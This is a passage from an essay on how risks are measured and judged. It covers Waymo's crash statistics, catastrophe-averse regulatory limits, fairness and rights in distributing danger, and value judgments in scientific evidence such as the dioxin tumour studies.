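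An exposure measure can also leave out bystanders. If a heap of mining waste slides onto a village, a figure for deaths per thousand miners excludes the villagers who die. An analyst can report workers and neighbours separately, so that averaging over a large, safe workforce does not hide the danger to a few households.

Some planners require a project to have residents' consent, whatever its estimated risk. *Science, Values, and Risk* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1997) reports that during the 1980s developers cancelled or postponed 28 of 34 waste incinerators proposed for California. US communities refused such facilities however small the experts said the risks were. Guidelines from a national workshop therefore recommended letting residents investigate a proposal, negotiate its terms and refuse it.

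Surveys find that laypeople care whether a danger is voluntary, but the case for asking people's permission before exposing them to danger does not depend on that finding. For example, a surgeon needs a patient's consent even for a very safe operation.

### Waymo's 82 per cent

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It estimates that over the 271.3 million miles they drove up to June 2026, they had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It puts the rates at 0.67 such crashes per million miles for its taxis and 3.77 for human drivers.

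Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, even though its crash rate per mile fell. Most of the crashes were minor. Whether the city ends up with more injuries depends on what the robotaxis replace. Waymo's injury-crash rate there is 0.86 per million miles and the human rate is 2.49, so injury crashes fall overall if the robotaxis drive less than about 2.9 miles for each mile of human driving they replace. If the passengers would otherwise have taken a train, the robotaxis replace no human driving and add to the city's car crashes.

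The 82% reduction covers only miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver on ordinary streets in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little and where, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes occur. None of these areas gets much snow. The figure also averages results that range from a 90% reduction in San Francisco to 65% in Los Angeles.

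*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, based on state data, that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California had no passenger. If half of all Waymo's miles were empty, it would have 1.34 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, and the reduction would be 64%. This comparison is more relevant to someone deciding whether to drive or hire a robotaxi, because the ride also requires the empty miles.

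Empty cars might also lower the injury rate because nobody inside can get hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. It adds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are down by 82% as well. This is good evidence that empty seats do not explain most of the difference.

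The human baseline is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on similar roads in the same counties, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It says this baseline shows how its driving changes the status quo. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human standard "way too low" in a headline. Waymo has used a sober, attentive driver as a standard in other research, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so it cannot calculate their crash rate in the same way. In a study of insurance claims, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so changing the cars in the baseline made little difference.

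The comparison also depends on which crashes are counted. Waymo must report even minor incidents to federal regulators, but human drivers do not report about 32% of their injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for the unreported crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. Leaving out both the correction and the empty miles would give a reduction of about 48%, so these two choices considerably change the size of Waymo's advantage but do not eliminate it.

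The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' descriptions of 736 incidents involving self-driving cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or possibly for 22% of the incidents, and acknowledged that such coding is "necessarily subjective". Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury result is very close to Waymo's own.

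Crash severity matters too. Waymo (2025) chose to focus its public page on injuries and airbag deployments, although figures for minor collisions remain available to download. Crashes that seriously injure or kill someone are down by 95%. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically reliable one. Someone who cares mainly about deaths therefore cannot assume that they have fallen by 82% or 95%.

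### Whether the question settles the denominator

Slovic uses the coal example to support his view that there is no such thing as "real risk". But the owner and the union could agree on the number of deaths, tons and miners. The defence of objective risk used for the choice between counting deaths and counting cancers therefore applies here too, because the facts determine the rate once someone has chosen the question.

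This defence works when people agree on the question. It also explains why some denominators are wrong and can be corrected without taking a view about what matters. Suppose two cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. In the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. An analyst who compares a robotaxi company's rate of crashed vehicles with the national rate of crashes will make an average fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

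It works less well when people disagree about which question to ask. Crouch and Wilson's case for deaths per ton assumes that the nation needs a certain amount of coal, but someone who wants the country to burn less coal rejects that premise. The National Academies similarly criticize studies in the 1970s that compared coal with nuclear power without considering slower growth in energy demand. In Chester, the state and the residents could have agreed about every emission and still disagreed about whether officials should ask what one plant would add or what the city already endured.

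Facts can narrow such disagreements. If people would drive themselves when robotaxis weren't available, a comparison with ordinary drivers is informative whatever the ideal standard. But a regulator who asks whether robotaxis are safer than today's driving may still have to decide whether that is enough, or whether a company that puts them on public streets owes other people the care of a sober and attentive driver.

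Publishing several rates lets readers choose the one that fits their question, but a legal limit usually has to be based on one. Under a limit of one death per million tons, the invented coal mine fails before it modernises and passes afterwards. Under a limit of two deaths per thousand miners, the results are reversed.

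## How possible losses are added up

After choosing the harms, the unit and the exposure measure, an assessor must still combine many possible accidents into one figure. When the harms are deaths, the expected-value formula gives every death the same weight, regardless of how many people die together, who they are, or how unevenly the danger is distributed.

Suppose a quarry kills almost exactly one worker every year, and a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that kills 1,000 people. Both have an expected loss of one death a year. Over fifty years, the quarry will kill about fifty people, while the plant has a 95% chance of killing nobody and a 5% chance of killing a thousand or more. Hansson argues that there can be moral reasons to regard one of two such dangers as more serious even though their expected values are equal. Supporters of precaution, for example,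 want to give large but improbable accidents higher priority than their expected values imply.

The physicist Bernard Cohen calculated in 1985 that a meltdown that kills 50,000 people contributes only about 2% of the average health effects of reactor accidents. His figures imply an average of about 0.025 deaths per reactor-year from all reactor accidents. A regulator who wanted to lower that average would work almost entirely on smaller accidents, since preventing the worst one would leave about 98% of the expected harm. Someone who thinks a country could cope with many small accidents but not with 50,000 deaths from one might accept all of Cohen's figures and still work on preventing the meltdown first.

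### Four ways to expect one death

In *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, Linnerooth-Buyer (1993) compares four dangers facing a group of 1,000 people. Each danger has an expected loss of one death a year.

| | What the group faces | Chance that nobody dies | Most people who can die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered risk | Each person separately has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying | 37% | 1,000 |
| Suspect drug | A 1 in 10 chance that a drug they all take is harmful, which would give each of them a 1 in 100 chance of dying | 90% | 1,000 |
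| Single disaster | A 1 in 1,000 chance that all of them die | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| Concentrated risk | Two people each have a 1 in 2 chance of dying, and the rest are safe | 25% | 2 |

People with high cholesterol face something like the scattered risk. Many people prefer the scattered risk to the single disaster, and Linnerooth-Buyer separates two possible reasons. They may dislike large numbers of deaths from one cause, or they may dislike having one chance event decide the whole group's fate and prefer that each person's fate be decided separately. Someone with the second reason could object to the disaster without thinking that a death matters more because others die at the same time.

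### Limits on large accidents

Some regulators build an aversion to large accidents into their rules. They use an F-N curve, a graph of the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. It is Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve with deaths as the damage. Both axes usually have logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the number by ten. The regulator draws the limit as a sloping line, and a plant fails if any part of its curve is above that line.

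The *Report to the 10th Review Meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2025), prepared by the Dutch nuclear safety authority (ANVS), gives the country's limit for nuclear plants. Accidents that kill at least 10 people may have a probability of at most 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) per year. For N times as many deaths, the permitted probability is N² times smaller.

| Deaths | Highest permitted probability per year | Deaths multiplied by probability |
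|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |

The number of expected deaths the rule allows falls tenfold at each step. A risk-neutral rule, which is based only on expected deaths, would keep the last column constant and allow 1,000 deaths at 10⁻⁷. The stated purpose of the stricter rule is to avoid large-scale disruption to society.

If all 50,000 people in Cohen's meltdown died at once, the Dutch rule would permit a probability of only 4 × 10⁻¹³ per year. Cohen's figure of 10⁻⁸ is 25,000 times higher. But the Dutch limit covers only deaths within a few weeks. Cancers that appear years later count towards a separate limit on individual risk, so an accident whose victims nearly all died of cancer might not come near the limit on group deaths.

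Other limits vary widely. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020) collects formulas from several countries, which give these yearly frequencies for accidents with 1,000 or more deaths:

| | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Transport of dangerous goods, Britain | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Liquefied gas sites, US industry standard | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |
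| Industrial sites, Belgium | 10⁻⁸ | No separate level |
| Industrial sites, the Netherlands | 10⁻⁹ | No separate level |
| Hazardous sites and road tunnels, Switzerland | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹¹ |

Between the two levels, an operator usually has to show that it has made the risk as low as is reasonably practicable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) drew on the same survey and reported that the acceptable level for 1,000 deaths ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year. The 10⁻⁶ figure is for British transport, where the survey's formula gives 10⁻⁷. The most lenient regulator's limit is therefore at least 10,000 times the strictest regulator's.

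Part of the gap comes from what each limit covers. Switzerland applies its limit to each 100-metre section of a road tunnel, while Britain's limit covers transport risk as a whole. The Federal Railroad Administration report recommends judging a whole railway route at once. If regulators divided the risk by track length, a long route could pass and a short one fail even though both had the same expected number of deaths.

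The slope of the line also matters. The British and American limits require accidents with ten times as many deaths to be ten times less frequent, which analysts usually call risk-neutral. The other three require them to be a hundred times less frequent. Hong Kong and the Belgian authorities go further and permit no accident that could kill more than 1,000 people, although an operator may be unable to prove that such an accident has a frequency of exactly zero.

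Even the "neutral" lines do not simply limit expected deaths. Under the American standard, a site is unacceptable if accidents that kill N or more people happen more than 0.001/N times a year. A site with a 2 in a million yearly chance of killing 1,000 people, and no other danger, has 0.002 expected deaths a year and fails. Another site might have accidents that kill exactly 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 people, with yearly probabilities of 900, 90, 9 and 1 in a million. It has 0.0037 expected deaths a year, nearly twice as many, but is not unacceptable, because its accident frequencies reach the limit without exceeding it.

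### The case for counting every death equally

The main moral argument for expected value is impartiality. A passenger who dies in a crash with 99 others and a driver who dies alone lose equally, and so do their families. If an official spends more to prevent the passenger's death only because the other 99 would die too, the driver can reasonably object that the official values the driver's life less. Linnerooth-Buyer quotes the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein and her colleagues, who thought that officials have a moral obligation "to save as many lives as possible" and that this implies risk neutrality.

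The economist John Harsanyi took impartiality further in an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. He imagined people choosing a society's rules before knowing who they will be, with an equal chance of being any member, and held that they would choose the rules with the highest expected utility. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 1,000 people in Linnerooth-Buyer's example has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in all four cases. With the concentrated risk, for instance, they have a 1 in 500 chance of being one of the two people in danger and then a 1 in 2 chance of dying. If they care only about their own survival, they have no reason to prefer any of the four cases.

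The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but assumed that people did not know the probabilities. He concluded that they would make the worst position in society as good as possible. This principle would count heavily against leaving two people with an even chance of death. According to the encyclopedia entry, neither version probably helps much with real dangers, since people who live beside a chemical plant already know that they do.

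A more practical argument is that following expected values results in the fewest deaths in the long run. This is a good argument for a government that regulates thousands of separate hazards, because good and bad luck will roughly balance out across them, but it is much weaker for a single plant. Even after 1,000 years, there is a 37% chance that the chemical plant has never exploded and a 26% chance that it has exploded at least twice. With a hundred reactors, Cohen's worst meltdown would happen about once in a million years, which is too rare for deaths to average out within any government's lifetime.

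### Whether catastrophe aversion costs lives

Critics of catastrophe aversion say that it causes more deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who prefers a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death to a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths. The expected losses are 0.001 and 0.0005 deaths, so this person accepts twice as many expected deaths to avoid a chance of the larger accident.

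The same thing can happen with a safety budget. Suppose a government can afford either to make the chemical plant perfectly safe or to prevent two road deaths a year. If it chooses the plant, it gives up two lives a year to avoid an expected loss of one. After fifty years, about a hundred people will have died on the roads who could have been saved, and there is a 95% chance that the plant would not have exploded even without the spending.

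A strict limit on large accidents can also encourage many smaller ones. Under the Dutch formula, a depot that could kill 100 people is allowed 10⁻⁵ expected deaths a year. If its owner replaces it with ten depots that could each kill 10 people, each with its own limit, the ten together are allowed 10⁻³, a hundred times as many. Splitting a depot may well be safer in practice, but the limit does not ensure it.

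Linnerooth-Buyer replies that almost any public money could have saved lives if it had been spent differently. If officials were to blame for every death that a different budget would have prevented, they could pay only for things that lengthen lives. This shows that a government may sometimes put other goods ahead of saving the most lives, but not whether avoiding a catastrophe is one of those goods or how many lives it is worth.

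Avoiding a disaster may be worth some lives because a disaster does harm beyond the deaths. An explosion that kills 1,000 people may overwhelm hospitals, empty a town and destroy trust in the authorities, whereas 1,000 separate deaths across the same country would not. But an assessor can include these effects in the severity of the accident and still calculate an expected value. Some effects may also make a disaster less harmful than the same number of separate deaths. The economist Richard Zeckhauser reasoned that killing whole families together may cause less grief, because fewer relatives survive to mourn.

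Another reason is that people dislike having one event decide everyone's fate. Linnerooth-Buyer connects this with control, since a driver can slow down but a neighbour of the chemical plant can do nothing about the explosion. This is a fair objection to some disasters, but people do not always have more control over risks that cause scattered deaths. Air pollution might kill people one at a time, in different years, and they would have no more control than the plant's neighbours. If control is what matters, officials should give extra weight to the pollution too.

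Giving extra weight to large accidents, even after allowing for disruption and control, implies that deaths are worse when they happen together. Some people believe this, perhaps because the end of a whole community seems a different kind of loss. But they have to accept that, on a fixed budget, this weighting will probably lead to more deaths overall.

### Fairness and rights

Expected value also ignores how danger is distributed. The encyclopedia entry compares exposing one person to a 90% chance of death with exposing each of a hundred people to a 1% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so an assessor who goes by expected value must put one person in extreme danger, which most people would find unfair.

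Regulators can deal with part of this problem by limiting individual risk as well as societal risk. The Federal Railroad Administration report gives the example of an oil pipeline that avoids cities but runs past a small community. Its societal risk may be low because few people live nearby, while the danger to each of them is unacceptably high. The Dutch rules for nuclear plants set both kinds of limit, and cap each person's risk of death from a single source at one in a million per year.

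Wanting to avoid catastrophes can conflict with wanting to share danger fairly, as the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980. Linnerooth-Buyer explains his argument using her four risks. Most people think the scattered risk is fairer than the concentrated risk, which puts the whole danger on two people. But the concentrated risk can kill at most two people, while the scattered risk has about an 8% chance of killing three or more. Someone who judges dangers only by the number of deaths, and gives extra weight to large numbers, must therefore prefer the concentrated risk. Keeney concluded that, under expected utility theory, an official cannot consistently be averse to catastrophe and also prefer to spread risks evenly.

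The conflict holds only if we assume that the number of deaths is all that matters. Someone can prefer the scattered risk to the concentrated one because it is fairer, and prefer it to the single disaster because it does not let one event decide everyone's fate. Linnerooth-Buyer points out that expected utility theory, as Keeney uses it, cannot account for the second preference, because it assigns value only to outcomes, not to how chance produces them. She thinks this is a reason to doubt the theory as a standard for public decisions.

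A different objection is that people have a right not to be put in danger. In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson imagines a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole population outweigh the total harm to health. The neighbours bear all of that harm but get only a small share of the benefits. If an analyst weighs only the totals, a large enough gain to some people can justify any danger to others. Hansson notes that mainstream economists do not accept a greater total benefit as grounds for transferring money from the rich to the poor if the rich object, so it is odd for risk analysts to accept it as grounds for transferring danger.

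He proposes that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, which holds unless there is a good enough reason to override it. This right cannot be absolute, because every driver slightly raises the chance that someone else in town will die. The philosopher Robert Nozick saw that it is hard to exempt small probabilities from such a right, since people who believe in rights think that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights.

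Hansson's solution is to allow exchanges of risk. One person may endanger a neighbour by driving because the neighbour may drive too. More generally, a danger is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system that benefits the person exposed to it. This works well for ordinary driving and explains what is wrong with the factory. Its implications are less clear for a child who is too young to drive, or for someone who benefits from electricity in general but lives beside the only reactor.

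Objections about fairness and rights are compatible with measuring the size of a risk by its expected number of deaths. Hansson accepts that two risks with the same expected value are arguably the same size, and argues only that one may be less acceptable than the other. Aversion to catastrophe is harder to reconcile with that measure, because someone who thinks deaths are worse when they happen together will say that a risk of one large accident is bigger than a risk of many small ones with the same expected number of deaths.

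### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

Some decision theorists leave the numbers of deaths unchanged and change the weights on the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1982 method in which the weight of an outcome depends on its probability and its rank from worst to best. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a theory of this kind, in which a rational person may care more about the worst outcomes than their probabilities alone would justify.

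In Buchak's theory, the decision-maker starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Squaring the probability is a simple way to express caution. The chemical plant's worst outcome is 1,000 deaths, and the chance of avoiding it is 0.999. Squaring 0.999 gives about 0.998, so the plant counts as 1,000 − 0.998 × 1,000, or about 2 deaths a year. The quarry still counts as 1, because one death there is practically certain. A cautious person can therefore prefer the quarry without treating any death as worse than another.

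This kind of caution is much milder than the Dutch rule. Squaring at most doubles the weight of a rare disaster, however many people it kills. It also roughly doubles the weight of every other reactor accident, since all are rare, so Cohen's worst meltdown would still contribute only about two per cent of the total. A function that changes more steeply near certainty would have a larger effect, but someone has to choose it.

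With rank-dependent weights, analysts also lose the convenience of assessing accidents one at a time, because the weight given to each accident depends on what else might happen. Making a dam safer could change the weight given to a reactor accident, even if nothing at the reactor has changed.

### Risk neutrality as a choice

Using expected value means adopting an attitude to risk, although it can look like a neutral starting point to which nervous people add aversion. Suppose an assessor measures the severity of an accident that kills N people as Nᵃ. Expected value sets a = 1, which makes the chemical plant and the quarry equally bad. With a = 1.2, the plant is about four times worse, and with a = 2 it is 1,000 times worse. With a = 0.9 it is only half as bad, which someone persuaded by Zeckhauser's point about grief might accept. Accident records can help an assessor estimate N and the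 probability, but they contain no information about a.

Defenders of expected value can answer that a = 1 is the only value at which each victim counts the same regardless of how many others die. This is true and a strong reason to choose it, but it is a moral reason, and people can reject it without making a factual mistake.

Economists sometimes defend risk neutrality with an argument that looks purely technical. In cost-benefit analysis, the value of removing a danger is the amount people would pay to remove it. The scattered risk, the suspect drug and the single disaster all give each person a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, so, they argue, people should pay the same to remove any of them. Linnerooth-Buyer shows that this follows only if people care only about their own chance of survival and nobody else is willing to contribute. If people would pay more to prevent a disaster, the same method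 supports catastrophe aversion. An economist who dismisses those preferences as irrational is deciding which of the public's wishes should count.

A similar choice arises when deaths occur at different times. Cost-benefit analysts often discount future effects by a fixed percentage per year. At 3%, a death in fifty years counts as about 0.23 of a death today, and at 5% as about 0.09, so cancers that appear decades after a release of radiation count for much less. One argument for discounting is that a government could invest money now and use it to save more people later. But a death is no less bad for the victim because it happens in a later year, and an analyst who rejects catastrophe aversion on grounds of impartiality has to explain why the date of a death should matter when the number of other victims does not. Not discounting future deaths is also a choice, since it sets the rate at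 zero.

American judges had to consider the choice between expected value and caution after New York City banned large road shipments of radioactive material in 1976. Five years later, the federal Department of Transportation issued a rule that overrode such bans. According to one study, the most lethal credible accident would cause 5 early deaths and 1,800 later deaths from cancer, and had a probability of about one in a million. Multiplying the deaths by the probability gives an expected loss of about 0.002 deaths, which excludes sabotage because the study left it out.

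A district judge, Abraham Sofaer, ruled for the city. He thought the probabilities were too uncertain, and that some credible consequences are so grave that they matter however unlikely they are. An appeals court reversed his decision, holding that the department had acted within its discretion in treating such a remote possibility as insignificant.

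## Where the probabilities come from and how much evidence is enough

Judge Sofaer doubted that anyone knew the one-in-a-million probability well enough to rely on it. An assessor has to choose which harms to count and how to add them up, but a probability looks like a fact that the assessor can get right or wrong. If so, at least half of the expected-value formula is free of value judgments.

Whether risk is objective depends partly on what a probability is. A probability can be a frequency, meaning the share of cases in which something happens over a very long series, or the physical tendency that produces that frequency. It can also be the degree of belief that the evidence supports. A country with millions of car journeys a day can measure something close to the frequency of crashes. Nobody can do that for meltdowns in a new type of reactor, so the probability given is how strongly the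 assessors think they should expect one. They form this expectation using models and assumptions, and they need some grounds for choosing them.

### Accident records and fault trees

Long records are the best source of probabilities, but they contain little information about rare accidents. Suppose a type of reactor has run for 1,000 reactor-years without a core melt. The chance of such a record would be 95% if the true probability of a melt were one in 20,000 per reactor-year, as Rasmussen's team estimated, and still 37% if it were one in 1,000. Shrader-Frechette adds that the record of a new technology tends to understate its danger, because the rarest accidents have not had time to happen.

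When there are too few accidents to measure a risk directly, fault and event trees estimate it by combining the failure rates of parts, but the result depends on how the parts' failures are related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. But the valves are in the same factory hall, where one fire or maintenance mistake could disable them all. If the chance of such a fire is one in 100,000, the one in a billion estimate is too low by a factor of at least 10,000.

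When probabilities are very uncertain, some assessors give less precise figures. The *SPD Supplemental EIS*, a US government study of what to do with surplus plutonium, says that estimates for very unlikely accidents can be uncertain by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so it sorts accidents into broad frequency bands.

### Extrapolating from high doses

Regulators usually want to know what a small dose of a chemical does to millions of people, but toxicologists can only give large doses to a few hundred animals. The toxicologists therefore have to draw a curve from the doses they tested down to the doses people receive. Suppose 10% of animals develop tumours at a dose of 100 units, and none do without the chemical. If risk is proportional to the dose, as in a linear model, the risk at 1 unit is 1 in 1,000. If it is proportional to the square of the dose, as in a quadratic model,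 the risk is 1 in 100,000.

| Dose | Risk on the linear model | Risk on the quadratic model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻¹ |
| 10 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |

Both models fit the experiment perfectly. If ten million people receive a dose of 0.1, and people respond as the animals do, the linear model predicts 1,000 tumours and the quadratic model predicts one.

More experiments would be of limited help. If a laboratory gave 50 rats a dose of 10, the most likely result on either model would be no tumours at all. At a dose of 0.1, it would need about 30,000 rats to have a 95% chance of seeing even one tumour on the linear model. The philosopher Heather Douglas (2000) reports in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that a two-year study of 200 rats cost roughly $3 million in the 1990s. At that price, a study of 30,000 rats would cost $450 million.

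The same problem arises with radiation. Shrader-Frechette reports that, for a dose of 10 rads, a quadratic model predicts 560 extra cancers per million people, a mixed linear and quadratic model 4,732, and a linear model 10,630, excluding leukaemia and multiple myeloma. According to her, a National Academy of Sciences committee saw no reason to prefer one model to another at low doses.

Values enter a risk estimate when the evidence fits several dose-response curves and someone picks one because of the consequences of a mistake. A wide spread of estimates does not show that this has happened, because toxicologists can disagree about a curve for the same reasons that astronomers disagree about the distance to a star.

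### Expert forecasts

When records, fault or event trees, and experiments can't supply a probability, assessors ask experts, as modellers of AI risk now do. Experts can be badly wrong. In 1962, geologists studied a site at Maxey Flats, Kentucky, for the shallow burial of radioactive waste. According to Shrader-Frechette, they calculated that plutonium would take 24,000 years to move half an inch, and called the possibility that it would leave the site underground "nonexistent". Ten years after the site opened, plutonium was found two miles away.

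Shrader-Frechette puts the error at a factor of a million. Her distances and times imply a factor of about 600 million, but only if the plutonium travelled through the ground. Los Alamos National Laboratory, in a review of its research for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found that some plutonium had moved short distances from where it was buried. It also found that nobody had conclusively proved or disproved that waste left the site underground, with the possible exception of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The geologists were plainly overconfident, but the size of their error is uncertain.

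Other burial sites are clearer cases. IEER (2006), an American environmental research institute, reports that estimates of how fast plutonium moves at a site in Idaho rose a thousandfold after the plutonium reached groundwater 200 metres down. At Beatty, Nevada, forecasters expected no tritium to leave the disposal area, but it has since appeared 48 metres below the site.

Experts also disagree with one another. Shrader-Frechette reports that reputable assessments of a proposed gas terminal in Oxnard, California, differed by three orders of magnitude in their estimates of a resident's average yearly chance of dying in an accident. If the lowest estimate were one in 10 million, the highest would be one in 10,000. The lowest would be a tenth of the Dutch limit of one in a million, and the highest would be 100 times that limit.

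Shrader-Frechette says that cases like these show how much risk estimates depend on "methodological value judgments". The phrase covers any choice that the data do not determine, including a preference for a simpler model, which a scientist can have without judging how bad a cancer is. The errors about plutonium were factual, and measurements of soil and water revealed them. Such cases do not by themselves show that a scientist's estimate should depend on ethical values.

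### Rudner's argument

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the best-known version of that argument. He thought it too easy to point out that scientists have prejudices or that they choose which problems to study, since an opponent can reply that neither is part of scientific reasoning. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued instead from the way scientists reach conclusions:

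1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. Judging how bad a mistake would be is an ethical judgment, so scientists make ethical judgments as part of their work.

A drug company needs to be very sure that a batch does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, while a belt buckle manufacturer can be less sure that a batch has no defects. Rudner also wondered how certain the Manhattan Project's scientists had required themselves to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

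A calculation shows how the fourth step works. Let p be the probability that the drug is lethal, and suppose that releasing a lethal batch is L times as bad as throwing away a safe one. Releasing the batch has the lower expected harm only if p × L is less than 1 − p, or equivalently if p is below 1/(L + 1). If L is 999, the company should release the batch only when p is below one in 1,000. If the corresponding ratio for buckles is 9, the probability of a defective batch must be below one in 10. Chemical tests can lower p, but the company cannot use them to determine L.

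Scientists often avoid explicitly deciding how much evidence is enough by following custom. Many use a 5% significance level, which means that when there is no effect, one test in twenty will give a false positive. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook that says there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

Douglas explains that Carl Hempel, who introduced the term "inductive risk" in 1965, thought a value judgment is never evidence for a hypothesis. A drug's profitability, for example, is not evidence that it is safe. But a rule for accepting hypotheses can lead scientists to accept a true hypothesis, reject a false one, accept a false one or reject a true one. Nobody can say whether the rule is good without deciding how much each of these outcomes matters. Hempel thought that what matters in pure research is the growth of reliable and systematic knowledge.

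### Three judgments about dioxin

Rudner and Hempel wrote about the moment when a scientist accepts a hypothesis. Douglas argued that inductive risk arises much earlier, and illustrated this with studies of whether the toxic chemical dioxin causes cancer in laboratory animals.

One decision is where to set the significance level. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but more missed effects. If a study wrongly finds that dioxin is harmful, industry will probably pay for unnecessary controls, and if it misses a real harm, people may get cancer. Testing more animals would reduce both kinds of error, but at $3 million for 200 rats, a laboratory soon has to trade one against the other.

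Pathologists also have to decide how to classify the growths they see under the microscope. In a study published in 1978 that became central to dioxin regulation, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave female rats one of three daily doses, with about 50 rats per group, and counted liver tumours. A pathologist working for the Environmental Protection Agency recounted the same slides in 1980, and seven pathologists did so again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three counts differed. The seven pathologists disagreed about how to classify some of the growths and decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 count.

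Dioxin will look safer if a pathologist calls every borderline growth harmless than if they call them all cancers. Scientists normally guard against bias by hiding from the pathologist which animals received which dose. That was impossible here, because the livers at the two higher doses also showed recognisable signs of poisoning.

The third decision was how to interpret the tumour counts. Tumours were clearly more common in rats at the two higher doses, but not at the lowest. Some toxicologists inferred that dioxin is harmless below a certain threshold. Nearly all the tumours at the higher doses were in livers that dioxin had already poisoned, which supported their view, since the cancers might have been a by-product of damage that small doses do not cause. Others replied that 50 rats are too few to reveal a 1% increase in cancer, which would be serious in a population of millions. Countries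 that assumed a threshold set their limits about 100 times higher than those that did not, such as the United States.

Douglas argues that these scientists *ought* to consider the foreseeable consequences of a mistake, as anyone else should. She does not show that concern for industry or for public health swayed any of them. She accepts that the duty to consider consequences lapses when a scientist is practically certain, or when an error could not affect anyone, as in research on beams of atoms. She also holds that a scientist may not believe something because it would be convenient.

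### Reporting a probability instead

Scientists might escape the argument by assigning probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting them, and leaving decisions to other people, as Jeffrey (1956) proposed in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. The same probability of live virus could be low enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but too high for vaccinating children. The hypothesis that the batch is safe does not specify who will receive it, so there is no single standard of evidence for accepting it. A scientist can instead report the probability, say one in 500, and let the vet and the paediatrician each decide.

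Rudner had answered this proposal three years earlier. He wrote that a scientist who determines that the probability is p is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so again has to decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough.

This answer is inadequate as it stands, because a person can be 80% confident of rain without first accepting a theory about their own confidence. Jeffrey can likewise say that a scientist's degree of belief reflects the evidence, but he has more trouble accounting for the judgements behind that evidence. The probability that dioxin causes cancer at a certain dose depends on the number of tumours, and someone had to decide what counted as a tumour. In principle, the pathologists could have given a probability for every slide, and the toxicologists could have included all of these in their calculations, along with a probability for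 every assumption about liver disease. Hansson argues that human minds cannot do this. To think about anything complicated, people have to treat many uncertain things as settled for the time being, and it is reasonable to take more care over this when a mistake would be serious.

Scientists who advise governments also have to report their conclusions in a form that officials can use. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion by considering the various forms such advice can take. Suppose an agency sorts accidents by whether they are more or less likely than one in 10,000 a year, and an assessor's best estimate for an accident falls almost exactly on the line. The assessor still has to choose a band, and the consequences of choosing wrongly seem relevant to that choice.

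The philosopher Gregor Betz thinks scientists can avoid such choices by hedging. They can report a range, list the possibilities that the evidence has not ruled out, or say what follows if a given assumption is true. If they hedge enough, their claim is beyond reasonable doubt, and nobody has to weigh how bad it would be if the claim were wrong. For example, the pathologists could have recorded some growths as "borderline", and the toxicologists could have published results both with and without a threshold.

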